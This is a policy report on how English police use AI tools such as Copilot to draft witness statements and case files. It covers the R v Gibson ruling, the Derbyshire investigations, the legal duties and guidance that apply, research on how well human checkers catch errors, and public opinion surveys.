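According to *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026), the officer uploaded the transcript of the victim's interview to Copilot and asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible", with a focus on the knife offence. The officer quoted from the sentencing guideline and told Copilot to make the statement fit the higher category of harm. The officer's stated aims were to get the highest sentence and to produce a text so "tear-jerking" that it would make a judge weep.

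English judges use guidelines that sort offences partly by the harm they caused, and a higher category generally means a longer sentence. In one case, an officer chose the harm category first and then had software describe the victim's suffering to match it.

The Court of Appeal called this "deplorable". It said that no officer should prepare any witness statement this way, and that nobody should rely on such a statement in a criminal case. But it rejected Gibson's complaint because the statement had not increased his sentence. The sentencing judge had apparently recognised the text as rhetoric and taken from it only that the attacker wore a balaclava and that the victim feared he meant to kill her. The Court was satisfied that she had said both things in her interview and that Copilot had not made them up.

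An appeal against sentence is about whether the offender received the right punishment, so a court can condemn what the police did and still find that it made no difference to the sentence.

Gibson was protected because a judge noticed the statement's style, which was easy to spot because the officer had asked for something extreme. A request for a slightly stronger statement might have produced text that nobody would question. In the American blind test, experienced supervisors couldn't tell which police reports officers had written with AI. The victim may also have been harmed, because a judge who can't tell which words in a statement are hers may give less weight to real effects of the crime.

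Dolan and Hill don't explain how the defence learned about Copilot, or whether the victim read the statement before it went to court. The wording of the officer's instructions survived, which gave the judges unusually direct evidence of what the officer intended. By contrast, an officer who talks a victim into stronger wording in an interview room may leave no record. By the time of the judgment, the officer was off frontline duties and under investigation over this and other cases. The number of defendants in those cases is not publicly known.

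### What makes a witness statement valid

Witnesses don't have to write their own statements. An officer can take the doorman's account over the phone, write it up and read it back to him. Lawyers can check a draft for completeness and suggest that the witness deal with a relevant point it leaves out. Dolan and Hill list the requirements that the finished statement must still meet:

- it accurately reflects the witness's own evidence, free from anyone else's influence;
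- it keeps to the witness's factual account;
- it contains no legal argument or advocacy, and no opinion that the witness isn't entitled to give;
- the witness has read it, or someone has read it to them, before they accept it;
- the witness has signed it to confirm that it is true;
- it contains the required declaration of truth.

A prosecutor can easily check that a statement has a signature and a declaration, but will find it much harder to tell whether the words are the witness's own. A tired witness may sign a fluent draft because it sounds about right, even if it contains an invented detail, such as the brown hair in the draft by ADA, the Hertfordshire tool.

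Thorne calls the underlying requirement provenance, meaning that a court should be able to establish where information came from and what reason there is to believe it. A signature on an AI-drafted statement does not show what the officer gave the software, what it produced, what anyone then changed, or whether a complete record exists, all of which Thorne suggests a defence lawyer might ask about.

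Dolan and Hill think the Court of Appeal objected to the corruption of the evidence, not to AI as such. On that reading, software could still draft a neutral statement from a recording if the witness then checked it properly. The Court's wording is less clear. It condemned statements prepared "in this way", which could mean only those written with instructions to influence the sentence, or any statement Copilot was asked to write from an interview transcript. Forces that want to use drafting tools may need official guidance or another case to settle the point.

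Lawyers were writing argumentative witness statements long before AI. In JD Wetherspoon v Harris (2013), a civil case, the judge criticised one full of argument and commentary and found that those parts should be struck out. Dolan and Hill suggest changing the declaration of truth. Signatories could confirm that AI had not produced the statement, which would rule out tools such as ADA. Alternatively, they could declare that AI had helped, as the House of Lords now requires for written evidence to its committees. That declaration would allow drafting tools and prompt the defence to ask for the recording and earlier drafts.

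### The Derbyshire investigations

By mid-June 2026, Derbyshire Constabulary had confirmed a criminal investigation into one of its officers. Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026) quotes the force as saying that the officer had allegedly used AI "to create evidential material in a number of cases". The suspected offence is perverting the course of justice, which covers acts such as fabricating evidence to influence a case. The force removed the officer from frontline duties but did not name him, disclose his role or describe the material. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Officer Accused Of Using AI To Create Fake Evidence* (2026) reports that the concerns came from inside the force, though the phrase "fake evidence" in its headline goes further than the force's statement.

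The Financial Times reported the more detailed allegations. AI Brief's summary of the story, *UK rape convictions reviewed after detective allegedly used AI chatbot for paperwork* (2026), attributes them to one unnamed person familiar with the matter. That person said a detective had asked AI software to slant documents towards the outcomes police wanted. The documents allegedly included victim impact statements and briefings for prosecutors. Irish Legal News' *England* also reports an allegation that the detective wanted material likely to support charging decisions, and quotes a source who said he used "good-sounding words" to achieve results he believed were justified.

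The detective had worked on several rape investigations and other types of case. Several rape convictions are now under review. The CPS said it was in contact with defence lawyers and the courts about the affected cases, but did not say how many convictions were involved. The allegations are unproven, and Thorne reported in late August that the investigation was continuing without charges.

A review doesn't mean that a conviction is wrong. If the allegations are true, the consequences would depend on which document the detective slanted and who relied on it. A slanted briefing might have persuaded a prosecutor to charge in a weak case, although a jury would then have heard the witnesses for itself. A slanted statement about a victim's suffering would be more likely to affect the sentence than the verdict. Using AI to alter a complainant's account of the attack would be more serious, because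 the defence may have tested her evidence against words she never used. The published reports don't establish that this happened. The review may also harm complainants, who face more uncertainty, and possibly another trial, through no fault of their own.

On 22 October, the IOPC gave details of an investigation into a senior Derbyshire detective. TechSpot reports that the detective allegedly used Copilot to formulate policy decisions, assess and manage risk, and justify decisions in criminal investigations. The detective also allegedly entered sensitive operational and personal information. The force reviewed the detective's use of AI and referred the matter on 23 June to the IOPC, which began investigating in August. The detective has received a gross misconduct notice, which means the allegations could justify dismissal if proved, but the IOPC has made no finding.

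In a major investigation, a policy decision is usually a choice about its direction, such as whom to treat as a suspect or which line of enquiry to drop. The lead detective records the decision and the reasons for it so that supervisors, and sometimes a court, can examine them later. Copilot could write reasons that contain no invented facts and treat both sides fairly, but the record would still be misleading if the detective had not weighed those reasons. At trial, the detective might be unable to explain why the police never looked for a second attacker. Asking Copilot wouldn't help because, as Thorne points out, its explanation may be newly generated text and not a reliable record of how it reached the answer.

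Letting AI make a decision about risk could do harm much sooner. If an officer asks an AI tool whether a victim is safe at home and acts on a wrong answer, the attacker may reach her before anyone reviews the file.

Derbyshire had approved Copilot in May 2025 for tasks such as drafting reports and summarising information, but barred officers from entering operational, sensitive or personal data. An officer can hardly summarise a witness statement without entering such data, so the condition effectively ruled out using Copilot on case files. The force relied on officers to obey this condition while Copilot was available on the same computers as the statements. The IOPC is examining the detective's use of Copilot from May 2025 until June 2026.

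The two Derbyshire investigations appear to concern different people. *Senior UK Police Detective Investigated for Using AI to Maintain Case Records*, an unsigned and undated web summary, treats them as separate and gives the rank of the officer in the IOPC case as detective chief inspector. This is weak evidence, but there is no stronger public evidence that they are the same person. No public source confirms that either detective was the officer in R v Gibson. The allegations about slanted victim statements in Derbyshire resemble what happened in Gibson, but Dolan and Hill do not name the force in that case.

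### Why the cases don't give a rate

These four cases show several ways police can misuse AI, but not how often they do. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many documents officers write with AI and how many of those contain invented or slanted material. Neither figure appears to be public, so the four cases could be almost all the serious misuse in England and Wales or a tiny part of it.

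The public is also more likely to hear about mistakes that are easy to check. Football results are easy to look up, and Dutch police were able to contradict the account of events in Amsterdam. But a mildly slanted case summary that persuades a prosecutor gives nobody an obvious reason to complain, and a defendant who pleads guilty may never learn that police used AI to help write the papers against him.

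Asking forces does not reliably show how their officers use AI. Asked in a freedom of information request about complaints over AI-generated witness statements, Cleveland Police said it held no information and did not use AI to transcribe such statements. That answer covers the force's approved practice, but not what individual officers type into Copilot. Guildford had also assured Parliament that his force did not use AI.

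Reviewing the rest of a person's work helps show whether a known error was isolated. Legal Futures, a news site for lawyers, reports that after a CPS lawyer relied on invented case citations, senior managers reviewed 78 of the lawyer's cases and found no similar problem. Even if those cases were a random sample of the lawyer's work, the true error rate could be nearly 4 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The result also can't show how often other lawyers make such errors. Checking for slanted witness statements takes longer than checking citations, because a reviewer can look up a citation in seconds but has to compare a statement with the original interview.

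Researchers at the University of York point out that even when an officer is jailed for corruption, violence or sexual abuse, the authorities have no legal duty to review earlier convictions in which that officer played a key role. They support a change known as Trew's Law, named after Winston Trew, who was convicted on a corrupt detective's evidence and spent nearly 50 years trying to clear his name. It is therefore largely up to the force and the CPS whether anyone checks the past cases of an officer who misused Copilot.

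A force could estimate the rate by taking a random sample of recent statements, retrieving any Copilot instructions used to write them and comparing each statement with a recording of the witness. The instructions in Gibson survived, so at least some forces may have the records to do this. The check would miss officers who used a chatbot on their own phones.

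## Safeguards, human checking and public opinion

Parliament has not passed a law specifically on police use of AI for paperwork. Forces must instead follow general law on data protection, equality, human rights and evidence. The College of Policing and the police chiefs have added guidance on AI, but a chief constable can decide not to follow it. Both the law and the guidance depend heavily on a person checking what the software produces.

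### What the law requires

Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 governs how police handle personal data when they investigate crime. Under its six principles, they must use data lawfully, fairly and for a specific purpose, and use no more than they need. They must also keep it accurate and secure, and delete it when they no longer need it. The same duties apply whether a constable or software drafts a case summary.

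A police force doesn't normally need a person's consent to put their statement through an AI tool, because it can rely on the processing being necessary for police work. The policy brief *Don't Let AI Do the Policing* (Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop on testing language models that PROBabLE Futures ran with the National Police Chiefs' Council and the Home Office in November 2025. Some participants wanted police to ask for consent first. Others pointed out that a victim in distress may be unable to give it freely, and that anyone who consents can later withdraw. The brief suggests that forces consider relying on necessity but tell people clearly when they use AI to process their information.

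For AI drafts, the most important principle is accuracy, set out in section 38. Police must check the quality of personal data before they pass it on, and take all reasonable steps not to send anything inaccurate or incomplete. As far as possible, they must separate facts from personal assessments. They must also give the recipient the information needed to judge how accurate and reliable the data is, and tell the recipient if they later find that it was wrong. A prosecutor could reasonably want to know whether software wrote a summary before deciding how far to trust it. But section 38 doesn't mention AI, and there seems to be no court ruling on whether it requires police to disclose that they used it.

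The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the rules on decisions that a computer makes alone. Previously, police could not make a fully automated decision with a serious adverse effect on someone unless another law required or authorised it. They now have more freedom to make such decisions, though stricter conditions remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Police must normally tell the person affected about the decision and let them make representations, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Police can postpone these safeguards to protect an investigation, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

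A decision counts as fully automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". In the pub assault case, an officer approves the draft summary and a prosecutor decides on the charge, so these safeguards probably don't apply. But if the officer approves the draft without reading it and the prosecutor reads nothing else, neither has checked what the software wrote. The prosecutor still makes the decision, so the Act gives the suspect little help if the summary is bad.

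Equality law can require more testing than forces expect. In the Bridges case in 2020, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had not done enough to check its facial recognition software for unacceptable bias. The duty behind that ruling covers everything a public body does, so a force buying transcription software should also ask whether it works equally well for different groups of speakers.

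For more than two decades, English courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The Post Office scandal discredited this rule of evidence. Sub-postmasters were convicted of stealing money that was missing only in the records of Horizon, a faulty accounting system, and they had no way to prove the fault.

In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice published the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) to seek views on changing the presumption. According to EWI's *Call for evidence Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a notice for expert witnesses, the ministry wanted any reform to cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but not evidence merely recorded by a device. The presumption would then still apply to the pub's CCTV footage but might no longer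 apply to an AI transcript of its soundtrack.

In their submission, the academics at PROBabLE Futures argued that developers and prosecutors should have to prove that a system is reliable. They also wanted prosecutors to accept that errors by probabilistic software can be important evidence for the defence. Computer Weekly reported that BCS, the professional body for IT, told the ministry that the presumption was increasingly unfit. The lawyer Stephen Mason, who has campaigned on the issue for years, proposed a regularly updated code of practice for judges and lawyers. The call for evidence closed in April 2025. In September 2026 the government's website still listed it as closed, without an outcome, so the presumption appears to remain in force.

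The presumption is a poor fit for generative AI in any case, because a language model that invents a sentence, unlike a till that adds up wrongly, may be working as its developers built it. A court could accept that the software was working and still have no reason to believe the summary.

### What the guidance adds

All members of the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) endorsed its *Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Policing* (2023) on 28 September 2023. Anyone who develops or uses AI in policing must give "due regard" to its principles, which means considering them seriously but not necessarily following them every time. UKAuthority's *Police adviser publishes principles for use of AI* lists the main ones: police AI should be lawful, transparent, explainable, responsible, accountable and robust. CENTRIC's *Guidance for Implementing AI Accountability in Policing* (2025)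 adds that the covenant calls for "Maximum Transparency by Default". Few forces have used the government's existing format for publishing details of their algorithms, which suggests that endorsement alone achieves little.

More practical advice followed in 2025, when police chiefs produced an AI playbook and a checklist for responsible use. The College of Policing also published *Building AI-enabled tools and systems* (2025), a guide for people running AI projects. It covers how to select, test and introduce a tool but "does not introduce new obligations".

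The College of Policing's section on oversight, *Governance* (2025), is the most specific. It tells forces not to deploy AI without ethical scrutiny. For high-risk tools, it strongly encourages an independently chaired committee that includes academics and people who reflect the local population. The committee can only advise the chief constable, who makes the decision. Forces should document all their decisions, the products they considered, the committee's advice and its effect. They should also record trade-offs, such as choosing a more accurate tool whose results are harder to explain.

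The police and crime commissioner's office is supposed to set up and run these committees. The white paper would abolish the commissioners, so the government will have to make another body responsible for the committees or lose one of the few local checks on police AI.

Individual forces can be stricter. Surrey Police and Sussex Police's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars staff from using language models to create documents that may enter the criminal justice system unless they have consulted the legal and information teams and the person responsible for the risk has signed it off. Staff must work through a flowchart before using a language model at all, and they need a data protection assessment and a sign-off before entering personal or operational data.

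Under the policy, staff must switch off chat history where they can, so that police information doesn't end up in the supplier's training data. But this could also erase the record of what an officer asked for. In R v Gibson, the officer's surviving instructions were the best evidence of what had gone wrong.

National training on Copilot became available on 25 August 2026, well after many officers had begun using it. The College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026) describes an online course of about ten minutes, which the College developed with PoliceAI. The course's slogan is "Use. Check. Own." It teaches officers to consider the source, sense and impact of anything Copilot writes, and tells them that they remain accountable for it. Officers must not use Copilot to create, review or edit evidential material unless their force's governance process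 has specifically approved that use. PoliceAI planned to open a Copilot Centre of Excellence in the autumn, where forces could share instructions, uses and lessons.

The ban on unapproved evidential use is clear and would have covered the statement in Gibson. Ten minutes is enough to teach that rule, but not to practise spotting that a summary of 300 messages has left one out.

### Approving one AI draft

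Suppose the force investigating the pub assault has approved a case file assistant, which drafts the summary for the prosecutor. According to the draft, the suspect "became aggressive" and punched the injured man, and two witnesses saw it. The investigating officer must decide whether to approve the draft.

To meet the duty of accuracy, the officer needs to compare each claim with the statements, the video and the interview. "Became aggressive" is an assessment, so the officer should replace it with what the camera shows or make clear whose opinion it is. The summary also has to be fair to both sides, but this draft leaves out self-defence, an omission the officer can notice only by knowing the case. Thorne likewise treats reading an output as a weaker safeguard than checking it against the evidence.

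There seems to be no national rule that an officer must record what they compared an AI draft with, or what they changed. Police must keep relevant material, including drafts of witness statements that differ from the final version. The 2018 Act requires logs of when people alter, consult or disclose personal data in automated systems. The College's list of things to document is mainly about the force's decision to adopt a tool.

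The defence may receive the summary early in the case without learning that software wrote it. The officer's instructions to the software and the first draft of the summary may belong on the schedule of unused material, like earlier versions of a witness statement. If the first draft wrongly said that the suspect admitted starting a fight, and the officer corrected it after listening to the interview, the error could help the defence challenge a transcript by the same software elsewhere in the file. But the prosecutor can consider disclosing the draft only if the force kept it and the officer listed it.

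| | Legal duty | Guidance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check | Verify accuracy and separate fact from assessment | Consider source, sense and impact | No set method or minimum time |
| Record | Keep relevant material and system logs | Document the choice of tool and its risks | No standard record of the check on each draft |
| Disclose | Give the defence anything that meets the disclosure test | Be transparent by default | No automatic notice that AI wrote a document |

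A defence lawyer would need much more than a notice to challenge the draft. *From Weapons to Events* (2026), a study of AI that describes police video, lists what is necessary: being told that AI made the claim, the part of the footage it relies on, the version of the model, a log of its output, and its error rates in similar conditions. Those conditions can matter a great deal, for example when police film a fight outside a pub. On recordings with shouting or crowds, the systems scored between 37.8 and 49.7 out of 100 for identifying events, on a measure that combines precision and recall.

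The Electronic Frontier Foundation found no meaningful way to audit the use of Draft One, an American tool that writes police reports, because it doesn't save the first draft. Without that draft, nobody can later tell the software's words from the officer's. A British force could avoid this problem by buying only tools that store drafts.

### Whether people notice the errors

If software put a serious error into one summary in 20, 9,000 of the roughly 180,000 files that police send to prosecutors each year would contain one before an officer checked them. If officers caught four out of five, 1,800 would still reach a prosecutor. Both rates are invented for illustration, because there seems to be no published experiment in which researchers planted errors in English case files and counted how many officers found, and the available experiments test only parts of the problem.

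In the largest study, *Bias in the Loop*, which is not about policing, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 people in the United States to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers controlled the suggestions, so they knew which were wrong. They randomly varied whether the first three of the ten suggestions were right or wrong, whether people had to supply a correction when they marked a suggestion as wrong, and whether accurate work earned a bonus.

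People who had to supply the correction made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong answers. The bonus had no consistent effect. The best predictor of performance was a person's attitude to AI, measured in a separate survey a week earlier. Sceptics found errors more reliably than people who liked automation, who trusted it too much. The participants were crowdworkers copying numbers. An officer with a duty to a court may take more care, but also has more reason to avoid making corrections, since correcting one line of a summary may mean rewatching half an hour of video.

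In a blind test by Adams et al., American police supervisors who had approved reports for nearly 22 years on average couldn't tell which reports in the test involved AI. They gave those reports lower marks but approved them just as often. The researchers conclude that police need safeguards that don't depend on a supervisor spotting AI text.

An error can also change what the checker remembers. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated report of it that was either accurate or contained false details. The false details significantly damaged readers' memory of the incident and affected how they saw it, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

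An officer who approves a draft may have to give evidence about the arrest a year later. If the draft has altered the officer's memory, questioning the officer is no longer an independent check on the draft. Participants in the experiment only read about the incident, though, and someone who was there might remember it better.

Spearing and colleagues tested two safeguards: actively looking for errors and watching the body-worn video. They describe these as "largely effective" in their journal abstract, but call the protection "partial" in their conference poster, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026). Both safeguards also reduce the time the software saves.

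The workshop participants reached similar conclusions from experience. Ogbonna and colleagues call human oversight "a fragile safeguard" that depends on workload and on how the software presents its results. Participants who tried a tool for summarising video preferred timestamped bullet points to a polished narrative, because readers of a narrative tend to infer things the footage doesn't show. One participant asked which human was supposed to be in the loop, and when. The brief recommends building in "friction", meaning deliberate effort that keeps officers thinking.

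This need not conflict with the finding by Beck and colleagues that extra effort makes people correct less, because their participants had to work harder to reject a suggestion than to accept it. A better design would make approval the slower choice. For example, an officer could be required to open the footage behind each important claim before approving it, but be able to flag an error with one click. Nobody seems to have tested such a design on police case files.

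Ogbonna and colleagues also want experienced officers to get the tools first, because they know what a good file contains. They recommend that officers regularly do the same tasks without AI to keep their skills. They warn evaluators against treating time savings as proof of success, since a very fast officer may have stopped checking. PoliceAI's pilots could test this cheaply by planting known errors in a sample of drafts and comparing the time officers spent checking with the number of errors they found.

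### What the public and officers think

Most surveys on police AI cover many uses, from facial recognition to emergency calls, so their headline figures are a poor guide to public opinion on AI for paperwork. Two surveys include questions more closely related to paperwork.

CENTRIC's *Citizen Consultation on the Police Use of Artificial Intelligence in the UK* (2025) is an online survey of 10,114 people aged 14 and over, carried out between April and June 2025. CENTRIC is also PoliceAI's partner on the public register. Public First conducted the other survey, *Polling Headlines* (2026), for the Police Foundation. According to Walkden's *New Polling for the Police Foundation* (2026), the company surveyed 1,041 adults in Greater London online between 19 and 22 June 2026 and weighted the sample to match the city's population.

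| Survey | Question, in summary | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| CENTRIC | Do you support police using AI? | 61% support, 19% oppose |
| Public First | Do you support police using AI "generally"? | 33% support, 40% oppose |
| Public First | Should police use AI more if it helps them process information more quickly, or should they process it more slowly? | 64% more AI, 23% more slowly |
| Public First | Which worries you more: police failing to spot important information, or police using AI to analyse it? | 36% failing to spot it, 16% using AI, 38% both equally |
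| Public First | How far should police use AI? | 56% only to assist officers, 19% extensively, 6% not at all |

The 61 per cent figure comes from a UK-wide survey and the 33 per cent figure from a London survey a year later with different questions, so the drop doesn't show that the public has turned against police AI. The London survey took place in the same month as news of the criminal investigation in Derbyshire, but its results can't show whether the news affected people's answers.

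The question about speed is closest to ministers' case for AI paperwork, and people answered it much more favourably than the general question. But it offered them a choice between more AI and slower work, without mentioning errors or the possibility that checking would use up the time saved. The question about worries has a similar weakness, because AI may itself be the reason police fail to spot something. Someone who chose the first answer might welcome software that finds more evidence and object strongly to software that discards it unread.

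The first of the 32 situations CENTRIC put to its respondents described a local force using software "to automatically review the evidence and to produce a case file summary", which solicitors would then use to decide whether to charge someone. It didn't mention an officer checking the summary, so it goes further than anything the government has proposed. Of all the uses in the survey, automatic review of evidence drew the strongest demand for independent oversight, at 63.7 per cent, and buying police uniforms drew the weakest, at 36.7 per cent. The public version of the results lists only the most and least acceptable uses, and case file summaries are in neither group.

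Both surveys found that people want a human in charge. In the CENTRIC survey, 54.9 per cent trusted police to use AI to support their own decisions, but only 36 per cent trusted AI to make decisions on its own. The public's greatest worry was that police would blame AI when something went wrong. Three quarters wanted a compulsory accountability process before police deploy AI, and fewer than one in five thought there was enough accountability.

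Studies differ on how far explaining AI would earn public trust. The Police Foundation's *A safer city through technology?* (2026) summarises what 36 Londoners in three focus groups asked of police: show clearly how the technology works, "prove it is useful, explain the safeguards, and keep a human accountable". The think tank concludes that public support will depend partly on explaining the technology well. In CENTRIC's survey, explaining and justifying AI was the least effective of five measures. Thirty per cent said it would give them considerable or very high trust, compared with about 40 per cent for close monitoring or strong accountability. People in a focus group may ask for an explanation out of curiosity, without trusting the police more once they have it.

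There is very little evidence on officers' opinions of AI. The New Zealand Police Association's *Tech shift reshaping policing* reports that 93 per cent of respondents supported AI in a survey from October 2025. The survey's sponsor, Mark43, sells software to police forces. The respondents were 487 American first responders and 49 people in British policing. Even a random sample of 49 people could be wrong by 14 percentage points on an evenly divided question. There seems to be no large independent survey of British officers about AI and case files.

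### Adopting quickly or building safeguards first

The Home Office argues in *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* that AI can make investigations quicker and more thorough by letting officers find key information in minutes instead of days. It expects victims to get a faster service and more suspects to plead guilty early. It also says police should use AI only after a robust assessment, with clear responsibility for the results.

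Police chiefs also argue that the public loses out while officers sit at desks. The NPCC's *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* promises better outcomes for victims and "more officers on the frontline instead of behind desks". Alex Murray had addressed fears of automation in September 2024, saying in the NPCC's *Policing will always use artificial intelligence responsibly* that AI was not replacing officers, who would always make the final decisions.

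He was blunter about delay at the launch of the Police Foundation's report in February 2025. According to Police Oracle's *‘I called another chief constable’*, he said, "We are, in policing, governance heavy and engineering light." He argued that innovators sometimes have to "fail fast", and that forces would go ahead alone if a national centre was too slow. He also warned that if police wages rise with everyone else's while productivity stands still, the service will cost more and do less. Sixteen months later, as head of PoliceAI, he told forces to stop using some tools on court documents, where a failure is more serious than in office work because it can affect someone's trial.

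At the same event, the Police Foundation, a think tank, said too many chief constables lacked the "data literacy" to exploit AI and were too cautious about data. Muir and O'Connell wanted a full-time national lead for digital technology who could set mandatory standards.

The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK thinks about AI* argues for speed because people miss out on benefits when low trust slows the rollout of AI that works well. The institute surveyed 3,727 UK adults in May and June 2025 about AI in general, not policing. Its argument fits redaction well, because officers must keep blurring faces by hand for as long as the rollout is delayed. But the argument applies only to "well-functioning" uses, and police have yet to establish that AI works well for summaries and disclosure.

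JUSTICE, a law reform charity, wants the safeguards in place first. Its *Policing White Paper* (2026) commentary, from April, welcomes PoliceAI because the charity had called for a central body. But JUSTICE says a register of tools is not enough, and it also wants governance standards, public evaluations, impact assessments and continuing public participation. Liberty has also argued for regulation. CENTRIC recommends a statutory authority that could audit police AI and punish misuse, as well as logs of AI use in critical tasks that courts could examine.

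The two sides disagree less about whether police should eventually use AI than about who should bear the risks in the meantime. Delay keeps victims and suspects waiting and leaves officers doing work that software might do well. If police go ahead, undetected errors will mainly harm defendants and victims who had no say in the decision. Starting with tasks whose errors are easy to see and reverse would reduce both problems. The workshop brief suggests a similar order for types of case, beginning with offences such as shoplifting and moving to sexual offences only later.

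### Poor police data

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank, raises a different objection. Its *Police.AI* commentary, by Elijah Glantz and Pia Hüsch, argues that AI will only be as good as the data police give it. They think incomplete or careless entries by officers may be a greater obstacle than the age of the computers. They also see a contradiction in government policy, because if cutting paperwork means that officers record less, AI tools will be the first to work less well.

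Murray had addressed the general complaint in February 2025, a year before RUSI. He said the pioneering forces were on a "twin track", improving their data while already using AI. If police had to finish improving their data before using AI, he said, they would never use it at all.

Each argument is right about different tools. RUSI is most concerned about predictive software, which learns patterns from years of records and repeats their faults. Redaction software works on the video it is given, so old mistakes in a crime database don't affect it. A case file assistant is between the two. It can work without perfect national data, but if an officer never recorded that the suspect claimed self-defence, the summary will omit the claim and may still read perfectly well.

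AI could also help with the problem, as PoliceAI's first-year list includes tools that check the accuracy of crime data. The Home Office sees process automation as a way to clean up records before forces introduce AI. But the contradiction RUSI described remains if ministers cut the recording itself. They could drop a form that repeats information held elsewhere without doing damage, but not the only record of why an officer made a decision.

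### Who should evaluate the tools

PoliceAI tests products, and the government also expects it to help forces adopt them rapidly. Its host, the College of Policing, also evaluates tools, including CoPA, an assistant it helped develop. A team that helps develop or promote a product has reasons to hope it works, and may find it awkward to publish a bad result after persuading forces to try it.

JUSTICE says that the national body must be independent if it is to earn public trust and hold police to account. Neither the Home Office nor the College appears to have answered that point directly, but the factsheet includes points that could form a reply. Testing a model once for all 43 forces avoids each of them repeating the work or skipping it. A team that works with forces also has access to real police data, which outsiders rarely get. Chief officers, not PoliceAI, make the final decision on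 whether to use a tool.

Chief officers will rely on PoliceAI's test results, so separating the decision from the testing doesn't make the testing independent. The College has brought in outside consultants for some evaluations, which helps, but the client still influences the questions and may control publication. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* shows the value of outside work because it made unflattering results public, including that drafts from Hertfordshire's statement tool were harder to read than the average statement by an officer.

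Ogbonna and colleagues propose that independent people from universities, industry and charities design the tests, and that police supply the sensitive data. Prosecutors and other lawyers would help judge how serious each error was, and people from affected communities would also take part. Workshop participants also worried that evaluators might be biased against a tool and sabotage it to protect their jobs.

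The question will matter more if PoliceAI moves into the planned National Police Service, because an operational police organisation would then be testing tools for its own use.
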